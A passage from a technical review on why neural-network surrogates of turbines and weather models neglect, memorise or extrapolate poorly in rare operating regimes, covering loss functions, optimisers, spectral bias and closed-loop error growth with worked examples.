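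Weather forecasters call this the double penalty. A storm forecast in the wrong place adds one error where the storm was and another where the forecast put it, so forecasting a weaker, smoother storm gives a lower error. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) derives the amount of smoothing that minimizes squared error for a single variable. If the truth has a standard deviation of 1 and the forecast has standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$ with the truth, the expected squared error is $\sigma^2+1-2\rho\sigma$. This is lowest at $\sigma=\rho$, so a forecast with a correlation of 0.5 has the lowest error when its standard deviation is half the true one.

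They then retrained GraphCast, a neural-network weather model, with a loss that separates the strength of weather features from their placement. The retrained model represented details realistically down to 160 km, compared with 1,250 km before. *Shape and Time Distortion Loss for Training Deep Time Series Forecasting Models* (2019) had proposed a loss with a similar purpose for time series, because a flat forecast of a sudden step can have about the same squared error as a forecast that predicts a sharp step slightly late.

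Such losses restore the height of a peak, which helps when height matters, but they cannot supply missing timing information. In the formula of Subich and colleagues, a full-strength forecast with a correlation of 0.5 has a squared error of 1.0, compared with 0.75 for the smoothed one. An input that determines the timing avoids this trade-off between peak height and squared error. The ignition marker that Meyer and Maul gave to two of their Shuttle engine networks may have helped in this way.

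### Hidden variables in machines

In machinery, two regimes often have the same recorded inputs because nobody recorded the variable that separates them. In the turbine starts, that variable was probably metal temperature, which depends on how long the machine has stood since it was last shut down (the soak time). The passing gas gains heat from hot metal and loses heat to cold metal.

Two accelerations within a single flight can also differ in metal temperature. *Aerodynamic Characteristics in Transition State* (2022) describes a hot re-slam, in which an aircraft engine first runs at high power for at least five minutes. The pilot then pulls the power lever back to near idle within a second and quickly returns it to high power. During this manoeuvre the metal is hotter than the gas. An acceleration after a long idle can involve the same lever movement with much cooler metal. In simulations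 for a doctoral thesis, *The impact of heat transfer effects on civil aircraft engine transient performance*, heat transfer during a hot re-slam reduced the compressor's surge margin by 4%. The surge margin is the distance from the conditions that cause surge, a violent breakdown of the airflow through the compressor.

Wear changes over months, so within one run it acts as an unknown constant. A machine with a worn compressor needs more fuel to deliver the same power, and a network whose only input is fuel flow will average over worn and new machines. The helicopter networks may average over climb rate in the same way, since it is missing from their inputs, though unlike wear it can change during a flight.

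The turbine recordings of Bahlawan and colleagues cover changes in the bleed valves, which release air from the compressor during a start, but valve position is not an input. If a valve always opens at the same shaft speed, the speed implies its position, so a network does not need position as a separate input. Position matters as a hidden variable when the valve sticks or the control system changes the valve's schedule.

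### When history reveals the hidden variable

A recurrent network uses earlier measurements as well as current ones, so it can sometimes infer a hidden variable from its causes in the earlier inputs or its effects in the earlier outputs. For instance, a network could learn to estimate how much heat the metal has absorbed if it had a long enough record of fuel flow and speed. It may also be able to use the outlet temperature, since a high value in the first second indicates hot metal regardless of what happened before the start.

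*A hybrid learning method for system identification and optimal control* (2020) uses both kinds of evidence. One LSTM estimates the system's hidden state from past commands and outputs, and a second LSTM predicts the system's later behavior from that estimate. The paper compares the first network to a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating unmeasured states, and suggests that the estimate could include unmeasured influences such as walls and air flows.

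The look-back window, the stretch of history a network receives, limits what the network can infer. Many LSTMs are stateless, meaning they begin every window with an empty memory. *Reservoir computing for system identification and predictive control with limited data* (2024) explains that the memory of such an LSTM can't extend beyond the length of the window. That limit was 20 steps for the helicopter LSTM of Paniccia and colleagues. A stateful LSTM carries its memory from one window to the next, but *Data-Driven Forecasting of High-Dimensional Chaotic Systems with Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2018) notes that it needs a longer known history to set its initial memory.

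The more slowly the hidden variable changes, the longer the window must be. Suppose a difference in metal temperature decays as $e^{-t/\tau}$, with a time constant $\tau$ of ten minutes. After a 20-second window, 97% of the difference present at its start would remain. The inputs within the window would explain almost none of it, so the network would need a much longer record or an output that responds to the metal temperature. In a hot re-slam, a 20-second window might include the end of the high-power period without showing whether that period had lasted five minutes or a few seconds.

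Estimating constants such as wear may require a longer window than estimating changing states. *Conditional Diffusion Models for Amortized Bayesian System Identification* (2026) proposes the hypothesis that short windows should be enough to estimate hidden states because each measurement's influence fades with time. Estimates of fixed parameters should keep improving as the window grows, since every part of the record contains some evidence about them.

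No window within the run is long enough to capture soak time, because the machine cooled before the recording began. A network can distinguish a hot start only by its early effects. A closed-loop prediction would preserve this evidence if it began from the outlet temperature measured at that particular start, whereas an average over several starts would discard it. Even with the evidence available, the network must learn how to use it, which is difficult if the rare regime appears in only one or two training runs.

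### Predicting more than one outcome

If the operating history does not identify the regime, a network can output a distribution of outcomes instead of one number. The simplest version is a single bell curve with a predicted mean and standard deviation. In the example, these would be 492 °C and 24 °C, giving a 95% range of about 445 to 539 °C. This range excludes the rare outcome of 420 °C and includes temperatures well above any recorded.

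Bishop proposed the mixture density network to handle several distinct outcomes. It outputs the weights $\alpha_k$, centres $\mu_k$ and widths $\sigma_k$ of $K$ bell curves:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k(x)\,\mathcal{N}\big(y;\mu_k(x),\sigma_k^2(x)\big).$$

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded outputs as probable as possible. An ideal mixture network for the 20 starts would assign 90% probability to 500 °C and 10% to 420 °C. This corrects the impression that temperatures near 492 °C are likely, but the next start remains just as hard to predict. Choosing the more probable outcome would give 500 °C every time, the same as the median.

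The success of mixture networks on the robot arm does not carry over directly to turbine starts, because a start on any particular day has only one correct temperature. Bishop's mixture network reduced the positioning error from 0.0578 to 0.0053 by choosing the more probable elbow position, but it could choose freely because either position reaches the target.

The weights can still show where the inputs are informative. Guilhoto and colleagues simulated a particle that ended up at one of three fixed bodies. In one version, a single body, chosen at random, attracted the particle. A mixture network learned a path to each body, with weights that did not depend on the starting position. In another version, all three bodies attracted the particle, and noise disturbed its starting position. The weights were uncertain near the centre but sharper farther out, where the position was better evidence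 of the destination.

In a further test, a hidden coefficient determined whether simulated trajectories settled or grew without limit. A network trained on squared error predicted an average of the two outcomes, while a mixture network captured both. With only 50 training trajectories, the mixture network fitted new trajectories much better than flow matching, a more flexible generative method. This is encouraging for small datasets, though an outcome that appears only twice in the training data would be a harder test.

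*GGMPs* (2026) shows that mixture networks can fall back into averaging when they have fewer bell curves than there are distinct outcomes. Bishop's preliminary experiments suggest that a few too many do little harm. Training can also fail when the number is right. Chen, Bayrooti and Morad (2026), in *Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization*, trained networks with two bell curves on data from two equally likely sine waves. Under the standard loss, one broad bell curve sometimes covered both waves. Their modified training method separated the waves at all three learning rates they tried, but it did worse than the standard loss at assigning probabilities to unseen house prices, a result they attribute to overfitting.

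Quantile regression is a simpler alternative. It predicts the value $q$ below which a chosen fraction $\tau$ of outcomes should fall, where $\tau$ now stands for a fraction and not a time constant. The loss for one example is

$$\ell_\tau(y,q)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q.\end{cases}$$

With $\tau=0.5$, this loss is half the absolute error and gives the median. In the example, the 5th percentile is 420 °C and the 95th is 500 °C. This range includes both outcomes, but the two percentiles don't show that no outcomes fall between them. The 25th and 75th percentiles are both 500 °C, so an engineer who requested only those would miss the rare regime.

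Quantiles calculated separately at each moment do not restore a blurred peak either. In the spike example, the 90th percentile would be a plateau 60 °C high and 20 seconds long, although every real spike lasts 5 seconds. *Deep learning for spatio-temporal forecasting* (2022) reports that probabilistic methods trained with variants of squared error, in which it includes the quantile loss, tend to blur sharp steps.

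Small datasets also leave the probabilities uncertain. With two rare starts in 20, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 1% to 32%. More runs of the same kind would narrow that range, so they are more useful to a network that predicts a distribution than to one that predicts a single value.

In fault detection, predicting a second possible outcome can prevent false alarms but can also hide faults. An operator who knows that 420 °C is possible will not raise an alarm at a healthy rare start, but may overlook a fault that lowers an ordinary start to 420 °C. Distinguishing the two requires information about the regime itself, from an added sensor or an estimate of the hidden state.

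## Why training neglects regimes that the inputs do identify

Suppose engineers measure the metal temperature before every start and include it in the network's inputs. Hot and cold starts then have different inputs, so a network can predict both correctly. Training can still produce a network that predicts the cold-start value for every start, because hot starts contribute very little to the loss.

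Suppose a training set contains 20 ten-minute runs, each beginning with a 20-second start. The starts supply 3.3% of the windows, and if only two runs start hot, the hot starts supply 0.33%. An error of 60 °C throughout both hot starts adds as much to the mean squared error as an error of 3.5 °C in every window. Early in training, when the network is wrong by tens of degrees everywhere, nearly all of the possible reduction in mean squared error comes from the other 99.67% of windows.

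Larger errors where training data are sparse are common in practice. In *Exposing Blind Spots in Deep Imbalanced Regression Evaluation*, Puetz, Brandt and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the nine virtual-sensor tasks in the MuViS collection. They compared the ordinary average error with an average that gives every part of the output range equal weight. For PM10, a measure of airborne particle pollution, the equal-weight error was 4.4 times as large, and at the highest concentrations the network did little better than a constant guess. For battery charge, whose values cover the range more evenly, the two errors were almost equal. These comparisons concern rare output values, and extreme pollution may also be hard to predict for other reasons. A model with a single adjustable weight isolates the effect of having only a small share of the training data.

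### A model with one weight

Suppose the network already predicts the common regime correctly, and one weight $w$ adds a correction in the rare regime only. The correct value is $\Delta$, and the rare regime supplies a share $p$ of the windows. Apart from a constant, the loss is

$$L(w)=p\,(\Delta-w)^2.$$

Gradient flow is an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It changes $w$ at the rate $2p(\Delta-w)$, so a weight that starts at zero follows

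$$w(t)=\Delta\left(1-e^{-2pt}\right),$$

where $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Reaching 99% of $\Delta$ takes a time of about $2.3/p$, so a regime with a tenth of the share takes ten times as long.

| Share of windows | Correction learned by the time a 90% regime is 99% learned | Time to 99%, relative to a 90% regime |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 1 |
| 10% | 40% | 9 |
| 1% | 5% | 90 |
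| 0.33% | 1.7% | 270 |

Larger steps do not remove the difference. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, analyse a similar model in discrete steps and point out that training becomes unstable when the step size exceeds a limit set by the most common group. At the step size that fits a regime with 90% of the data in a single step, a regime with 1% of the data closes only about 1% of its remaining gap per step.

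The model assumes that the rare regime has its own weight, but in a real network most weights serve every regime. Heinlein and Taraz (2026), in *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts*, studied networks that predict a physical field as a sum of fixed patterns. How much each pattern counts in the squared-error loss depends on its size in the training data, much as a regime's influence depends on its share of the data. Under gradient descent, the updates for different patterns interfered with one another on balance, although less so in wider networks. Sharing weights still made the small patterns more accurate on new inputs than training a separate small network for each. A rare regime could likewise benefit from what the network learns in common ones, if the physics is similar.

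The delay also depends on the scale of the inputs. If the input that marks the rare regime equals $s$ there and 0 elsewhere, the correction becomes $ws$ and the exponent becomes $-2ps^2t$. Engineers often divide each input by its standard deviation, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for a yes-or-no flag. For a regime that covers 1% of the examples, this makes $s$ about 10, and the delay disappears. A network may therefore quickly learn a regime that has its own flag. If only a particular combination of ordinary inputs identifies the regime, there is no flag to rescale, and the network has to construct one in its hidden layers.

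### Weight penalties, early stopping and pruning

Engineers with few runs often add a penalty $\lambda w^2$ to the loss, because large weights tend to go with overfitting. In the one-weight model, the minimum moves from $\Delta$ to

$$w^*=\Delta\,\frac{p}{p+\lambda}.$$

With a strong penalty of $\lambda=0.05$, the network learns 67% of the correction for a 10% regime but only 17% for a 1% regime, and longer training does not change this. With $\lambda=0.0001$, it learns 97% of the correction even for a 0.33% regime, so the penalty matters only when it is comparable with the regime's share.

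Early stopping ends training when the average validation error no longer improves by much. Suppose the network's typical error is 5 °C in the common regime and 60 °C in the hot starts, which supply 0.33% of the validation windows. The mean squared error is then about 37 °C², of which the hot starts contribute 12. Learning the hot starts would eventually reduce this error substantially, but the reduction is slow. Training for another period as long as the common regime needed would lower the average by only about 1%, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide.

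The validation runs may also include no hot starts. If two of the 20 runs are hot starts and engineers pick four runs at random for validation, this happens 63% of the time, and learning to predict hot starts then doesn't improve the validation results. Otherwise, at most one hot start is left for training.

Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, measured how much longer image classifiers take to learn a minority class. On a two-class task with a 3% minority, a network reached 99% average training accuracy after 100 epochs (passes through the data) but took 140 to reach 99% on the minority. In a harder test, they cut one of ten classes to about 0.1% of the images. A network with 543,000 parameters took 5.5 times as long to reach 90% accuracy on that class as to reach 90% overall, while a network with 42 million parameters took about 2.5 times as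 long. They conclude that early stopping and undersized networks both favour the majority.

In another experiment, a network was trained on the majority alone until it settled, then on all the data. This second stage changed the weights by only 0.6% of their overall size but took 469 epochs. An engineer watching the weights or the average loss would probably have judged the network finished long before then.

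Pruning deletes weights to make a network smaller, for instance so that it fits on an engine's control unit. A common rule removes the weights closest to zero. In the one-weight model, a correction that training has barely begun to learn is close to zero, so it would be among the first removed. Real networks spread a correction over many weights, so pruning doesn't necessarily harm the rare regime, but the risk is a reason to check that regime again afterward.

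### The choice of optimiser

Adam divides each weight's update by the recent typical size of that weight's gradient. In the one-weight model the gradient is proportional to $p$, so the division cancels $p$. Researchers often study sign descent as a simpler stand-in for Adam. It uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every weight by the same amount per step, so $w$ reaches $\Delta$ equally fast in common and rare regimes. The weight then jumps back and forth around $\Delta$ unless the steps shrink.

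Small batches weaken Adam's correction. If a regime appears in a fraction $q$ of the batches, the average gradient of its weight is proportional to $q$, but the root-mean-square gradient is proportional to $\sqrt{q}$. Adam divides the first by the second, so the weight's average speed is proportional to $\sqrt{q}$. With random batches of 32 windows, a regime that makes up 0.33% of the windows appears in about one batch in ten, and its weight moves at about a third of full speed.

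Kunstner and colleagues tested the effect on images of handwritten digits. They kept the ten original classes, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes with five images each, so each group made up half of the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare classes, while Adam learned both groups. The same difference appeared in language models, where the classes are words, and in a linear model. It also appeared when every update used the whole dataset, so sampling noise was not the cause.

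Later work has explained the result and narrowed its scope. In *Provable Benefit of SignGD*, Yadav, Xie and Li (2025) proved that gradient descent needs far more steps than sign descent even in a simplified language model that learns only how often each word occurs. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) found that gradient descent with small batches had no particular difficulty with rare words, so imbalance does not always put gradient descent at a disadvantage.

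These experiments all concern classification, but models also learn rare groups slowly in regression. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, replaced the usual classification loss with squared error in a linear model that predicts the next word from the current one. The curvature of the loss along each weight then equals the frequency of the corresponding word, which is the same dependence on share as in the one-weight model.

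In text, rare words together make up a large part of the data, so neglecting them noticeably raises the average loss. A single regime with 0.33% of the windows has much less effect, so an engineer who compares optimisers by average error may see no reason to prefer Adam. Kunstner and Bach found that sign descent even needs more steps than gradient descent on large problems if word frequencies fall off quickly enough that a few common words dominate.

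Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence from regression in *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*. In linear regressions on two public datasets, they measured how long gradient descent and sign descent each take to reach the point where a minority of a given strength could begin to benefit at the majority's expense. Their fitted formulas imply that making the minority ten times weaker raises the ratio of the two times about eightfold in one dataset and 2.3-fold in the other. These times mark when a rare group can start to influence training, not when the network has learned it.

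In the same study, a network classified forest types from map data, with aspen as a hidden 1.6% minority inside a larger class. Early in training, AdamW, a version of Adam with a separate weight penalty, reached 64% accuracy on aspen, compared with 51% for stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random batch at each step. On the majority, AdamW reached 91% and stochastic gradient descent 88%. AdamW therefore improved accuracy more on aspen than on the majority, but accuracy on aspen remained much lower. Bachoc and colleagues likewise found that AdamW needed a similar proportion of extra training to learn the minority.

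Muon, a newer optimiser, treats a layer's weights as a matrix and gives all the independent directions of an update the same size. In one image test by Lezane and colleagues, accuracy on a rare class averaged 86% over the first 30 iterations with stochastic gradient descent, 92% with AdamW and 96% with Muon. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) describes networks trained on digits that appeared in their usual colour 99% of the time. Muon improved early on the other 1%, while a method based on sign descent took much longer. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved for a simplified memory model that Muon learns common and rare classes evenly, whereas Adam can leave large differences between them. These results are good reasons to try Muon on a regression task, but they do not show how it behaves with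 two rare runs.

Another option is Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the curvature. In the one-weight model the curvature is $2p$, so the share cancels completely. Lezane and colleagues find that the delay under Newton's method grows only with the logarithm of the imbalance. The method is impractical for large networks, but approximations such as the Levenberg–Marquardt method are practical for the small networks common in engineering, like those with a dozen neurons in the turbine study. No optimiser removes the shrinkage caused by a penalty in the loss, because the penalty moves the minimum itself.

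### Slow variation before fast

Networks trained by gradient descent also tend to fit gradual variation before rapid variation, a tendency researchers call spectral bias. A small change to the weights usually alters the output over a wide range of inputs, so training can adjust the broad shape of a curve more easily than its fine detail.

Duraisamy (2026), in *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs*, trained a four-layer network on the sum of four sine waves with equal amplitudes. The fastest wave had 15 times the frequency of the slowest and took 158 times as many iterations to learn. Theory for very wide networks predicts that learning time is proportional to the square of the frequency, which would give a ratio of 225. All four waves contributed equally to the loss, so the fastest wave's share of the loss cannot explain the delay.

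Rarity and speed compound each other. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, studied networks trained with squared error on unevenly distributed data. For a single input, they derived a learning time proportional to

$$\frac{k^2}{p(x)},$$

where $k$ is the frequency of the variation and $p(x)$ is the density of training data near input $x$. A feature that varies five times as fast, in a region with a tenth of the data, would take about 250 times as long. Their proof covers wide two-layer networks and data whose density changes in steps, and their experiments gave similar results for deeper networks. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) extended the theory for two-layer networks to more general uneven data.

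Early stopping is harder to get right when a network learns dense regions faster than sparse ones. In an example by Basri and colleagues, the network needed 40 epochs to fit the slow variation in the sparse region, and by then it had fitted most of the fast variation in the dense region. If that fast variation were sensor noise, stopping early enough to avoid fitting it would miss the rare regime, and training long enough to learn the rare regime would also fit most of the noise.

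A short transient is harder to learn if the output changes sharply over a narrow range of the network's inputs, which a rapid change in time does not guarantee. A network that receives only the time since the start command must learn a two-second pressure spike as a sharp feature. If it also receives the fuel flow and an ignition signal, the spike may be a simple function of them. Heinlein and Taraz looked for spectral bias in how their networks' outputs depended on the starting conditions. They found signs of it for two equations that describe steepening waves, but not for a third that describes a substance drifting and spreading. *FreIE* (2025) reports the bias in a range of time-series models, including linear ones. It also reports that a change of activation function that reduced the bias in simple networks helped little with time series.

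Duraisamy notes that supplying the inputs as sines and cosines of several frequencies can help a network learn fast variation more quickly, provided that the relevant frequencies are known. Spectral bias may also matter for pruning. According to *Spectral methods* (2026), Rahaman and colleagues, who were among the first to report the bias, found that changes to the weights disturb the fast components of a network's output more than the slow ones. Pruning changes the weights, so it might damage short transients before it visibly affects steady operation.

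Engineers should check that the recording resolves the transient before they blame the training. In *Fast Dynamic 1D Simulation of Divertor Plasmas with Neural PDE Surrogates*, Poels, Derks and colleagues (2023) trained networks to imitate a simulation of the hot gas at the edge of a fusion reactor. Time steps of 0.1 milliseconds were short enough for gradual changes in density, but the heat pulse in a sudden burst lasted only 0.3 milliseconds, or three steps, so they used steps of 0.01 milliseconds for the bursts. With the finer steps and 1,130 simulations, the network reproduced the general features of the bursts. Networks can therefore learn fast transients, but Poels and colleagues had far more examples than most test programmes can supply.

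### Memorising the rare runs

A large network that trains for long enough can instead overfit the rare regime. It fits the two hot starts almost perfectly, including the sensor noise and the peculiarities of those two days, and then predicts a third hot start badly. The remedies for neglect make this more likely. Bachoc and colleagues recommend larger networks and longer training, but warn that large networks may pick up accidental correlations. Kunstner and colleagues, who mainly studied training error, caution that fitting rare classes well can mean overfitting them.

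To compare the two failures, suppose hot starts need an average correction of 60 °C, with a standard deviation of 15 °C between starts. The table gives the expected root-mean-square errors for three networks trained on two hot starts. The memorising network applies the correction of one of the two training starts to a new start.

| What the network learned | Error on the two training starts | Error on a new hot start |
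|---|---|---|
| No correction | 62 °C | 62 °C |
| The average of the two corrections | 11 °C | 18 °C |
| A separate correction for each start | 0 °C | 21 °C |

Memorising is much better than neglect here and only slightly worse than averaging. However, its training error of zero gives no indication of the 21 °C error to expect on new data. If engineers used the training error to set a fault alarm, healthy hot starts would trigger it.

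Vitaly Feldman argued in a 2020 paper that memorising training examples can be necessary for good accuracy. When data contain many rare groups, some of them appear only once in the training set. A learning method cannot determine whether such an example is an error or the only sample of a group that will occur again. If these groups together account for many future cases, a method that does not fit lone examples will get many of those cases wrong.

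The argument depends on new cases resembling the memorised ones. Neighbouring windows of one start do resemble each other, but a start on another day, with different weather and a different soak time, is much less similar. This may be why the hot-start network for shaft speed failed in the turbine study.

Memorised corrections can also depend on chance. With few examples to constrain them, networks that start from different random weights may fit the same rare runs differently, so a single good result on a rare regime may be partly luck. Puetz and colleagues trained each network from ten random initialisations. For PM10, the 95% confidence interval for the average error was about ±3% over all the data, but about ±13% in the sparsest part of the output range.

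Engineers can usually tell these failures apart by calculating the error on the rare runs separately. A low training error on those runs and a high error on a new one indicate memorising, or a new run unlike the training runs. A high training error suggests either neglect or inputs that do not distinguish the regimes. To separate these two causes, engineers can retrain with more weight on the rare windows. If the network had neglected the rare regime, its error there should fall with little increase in error on the common regime. If the inputs are the same in both regimes, any improvement on the rare runs will make predictions for the common runs worse.

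## What a network predicts where it has no examples

A trained network returns a number for any input, including conditions absent from its training data. The turbine recordings include hot starts and cool mornings but no hot start on a cool morning, so the prediction for such a start has no effect on the training loss. Two networks can therefore fit the recordings equally well while their predictions for that start differ by tens of degrees.

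Suppose the outlet temperature in the first second is 490 K for a cold start in cool air, 505 K for a cold start in warm air and 565 K for a hot start in warm air. Let $h$ be 1 for a hot start and $w$ be 1 for warm air, with both 0 otherwise. A formula general enough for all four combinations is

$$y=a+bh+cw+dhw.$$

The three known temperatures give $a=490$, $c=15$ and $b+d=60$. The prediction for a hot start in cool air is $a+b=550-d$, and the data do not determine $d$. If hot metal adds the same amount in any weather, $d$ is zero and the prediction is 550 K. A network will still produce some value, which depends on its architecture, its random initial weights and the course of training.

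### How the architecture sets the continuation

The influence of architecture is easiest to see with a single input $x$. A network with one hidden layer computes

$$f(x)=b+\sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_jx+c_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function, which makes the network nonlinear. Many small engineering networks use the hyperbolic tangent, which levels off at −1 and 1. As $x$ grows, every neuron approaches one of those limits and the prediction flattens out at a constant. An LSTM with the usual linear output layer is bounded for the same reason, since each of its memory outputs lies between −1 and 1.

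Most modern networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Each neuron then contributes a sloping line on one side of a kink and nothing on the other. Beyond the last kink, the prediction is a straight line whose slope is the sum of $a_jw_j$ over the active neurons. Deeper ReLU networks also consist of a finite number of linear pieces, so their predictions end in a straight line along any fixed direction.

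Suppose the training data cover $x$ from 0 to 1, where the output equals $x^2$. At $x=1$, the output is 1 and the slope is 2. The table compares two idealised continuations at $x=2$, for a machine whose output keeps following $x^2$ and for one whose output stays at 1 because a valve has reached its stop.

| Continuation | Prediction | Error if the true output is 4 | Error if the true output is 1 |
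|---|---|---|---|
| Flat from the edge | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Straight line from the edge | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Neither architecture is safer in general, because we can't tell from recordings below $x=1$ whether the valve has a stop. Real networks also behave less simply than this. A hyperbolic-tangent network may keep rising for some distance before it flattens, and a ReLU network may have kinks outside the data, where no example constrains them.

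### Drift towards a constant

Networks with many inputs often behave in another way. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, proposed that their predictions tend to approach a single value as inputs become less like the training data. That value is the best constant guess,

$$c^*=\arg\min_c \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(c,y_i),$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss and $N$ is the number of training examples. For squared error, $c^*$ is the mean of the training outputs, and for absolute error it is their median.

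Kang and colleagues tested the idea on eight image and text datasets with three loss functions. The unfamiliar inputs included corrupted photographs, sketches in place of photographs, and skin images from other countries. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training set. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the network's predictions were to the best constant prediction. Some networks also predicted a variance, which rose on unfamiliar inputs, so the outputs were not simply shrinking towards zero.

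Their explanation is that the weights in the network's later layers respond mainly to the few directions in which the training examples vary. An unfamiliar input produces signals that lie partly outside those directions, so each layer passes on less of them. The output then depends mostly on the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. In the trained networks they examined, the accumulated biases gave an output close to the best constant prediction. They also proved, for a simplified class of deep ReLU networks, that signals outside a narrow set of directions nearly vanish.

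This is consistent with the straight-line behaviour of ReLU networks, which appears as inputs grow without limit in one direction, because the proof by Kang and colleagues covers inputs of limited size. A network's output may follow a straight line when fuel flow reaches twice its recorded maximum, while a window of ordinary values in an unfamiliar pattern is more likely to produce the drift.

Some inputs moved predictions away from the constant instead, including those an attacker designs to fool a classifier. Speckled noise in photographs of faces did too, and a network trained to estimate age gave higher ages as the noise increased. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A network that estimates speed from vibration could fail in the same way if it has learned to associate roughness with high speed and a sensor becomes noisy.

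They cannot yet predict when the drift will occur, and none of their datasets contained machine recordings. The effect is plausible in the tyre task, which has 550 numbers in each window, but a turbine network with a handful of inputs probably has too few.

Where the drift does occur, it is hard to notice because the best constant prediction of a turbine's outlet temperature is the average over all training windows, an ordinary value that would pass any check on the output range. A different training target can make the constant prediction more useful. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer, with 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With these rewards, the best constant prediction favours abstaining, and the network did abstain more often as the images became less familiar. Similarly, if a network learns only the error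 of a physical model, the combined prediction drifts back to roughly the physical model's output.

### Errors that feed back

In closed-loop prediction, a network's inputs can leave the range covered by the training data even if the real machine never does. A small error in one output shifts the next input away from the true path. If that input lies outside the training data, the network makes a larger error, which shifts the following input further.

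Let $e_k$ be the temperature error after step $k$, starting from zero, and suppose that

$$e_{k+1}=0.9\,e_k+\delta_k.$$

The factor 0.9 is the fraction of the previous error that carries over, and $\delta_k$ is the new error at this step. Suppose the training runs cover inputs within 5 °C of the true temperature, so $\delta_k$ is 1 °C in that band. Outside the band, $\delta_k$ grows by 0.3 °C for every further degree.

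| Step | Error if the band were unlimited | Error with a 5 °C band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 °C | 1.0 °C |
| 5 | 4.1 °C | 4.1 °C |
| 10 | 6.5 °C | 7.2 °C |
| 20 | 8.8 °C | 32 °C |
| 30 | 9.6 °C | 182 °C |

The two cases are identical until the error passes 5 °C at step 7. With an unlimited band, the error levels off at 10 °C, where the carried-over error and the new error balance. Outside the 5 °C band, the recursion becomes $e_{k+1}=1.2\,e_k-0.5$, so the error grows by about 10% per step at first and by nearly 20% per step once it is large. A 12 °C band would prevent this growth because the error would never reach its edge.

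How large the error can grow outside the training data depends on the architecture. A ReLU network's predictions can keep rising or falling in a straight line indefinitely, whereas those of a network with bounded outputs level off at some wrong value.

AI weather models also run in closed loop, with each step predicting the state of the atmosphere some hours later. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of one such model, Pangu-Weather, with different step lengths. Forecasts remained useful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps but only 2.0 days with one-hour steps.

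A network that predicts one hour at a time feeds its output back in 24 times as often as one that predicts a day at a time, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the difference in error growth mainly to the training data. Examples one hour apart contain fast, small-scale motions, whose errors grow quickly, and examples a day apart leave most of these out. In a simplified chaotic system, errors still grew slowly in networks trained only on the slow variables, even when the steps were ten times shorter. How much each step amplifies an error can therefore matter more than the number of steps.

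### Weather models trained without strong storms

Weather models provide the best controlled evidence on missing regimes. Their training data cover the whole globe for about 40 years, so researchers can remove one kind of event and retrain the model with plenty of data left. These experiments isolate the effect of a missing regime, but they don't test the effect of having a small dataset.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, a model that forecasts the weather in six-hour steps. Stronger tropical cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so the researchers removed every training sample with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This excluded roughly Categories 3 to 5 on the five-point hurricane scale. It also removed a quarter of the data,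 so they trained a control version on data from which they had instead removed the same number of samples without strong cyclones. They trained each version five times from different random weights and tested it on 20 cyclones of about Category 5, with pressures below 970 hPa.

The full and control versions forecast the intensification fairly well, although their storms were somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong storms followed the real cyclones for about a day. Once the pressure approached 988 hPa, its forecast storms intensified much more slowly, and their pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When Sun and colleagues started this version from a storm already stronger than any in its training set, it forecast that the storm would weaken.

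The problem did not show up in average scores. All three versions were about equally accurate on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the strong ones. The control version did as well as the full one, so the smaller amount of data cannot explain the failure.

Checking the range of each variable would not have revealed the gap either, because the reduced training set still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, in storms outside the tropics. These examples did not help, probably because such storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get it from heat released by condensing water. In a machine, these would be two different operating regimes that share some output values.

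A few closed-loop forecasts from the version trained without strong storms did reach 970 hPa, but only because they had become unstable, and they later blew up. Sun and colleagues had added random noise to the inputs during training and found it essential for keeping forecasts stable. The noise trains the network on states slightly off the recorded path, so its errors stay small over a wider range of states, but it did not supply examples of the missing storms.

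### Learning an extreme from other places

A regime that is missing from the training data in one place may be present in another. In the same study, Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic. On Category 5 storms in the affected ocean, these models did much better than the model trained without any strong cyclones. They still did worse than the full model overall, though the version without strong western Pacific cyclones matched it on three of 13 cyclones there.

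In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. Rainfall averaged over a 100 km square reached 60 mm in 12 hours, while the maximum there in the training data was 33 mm. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, still predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead.

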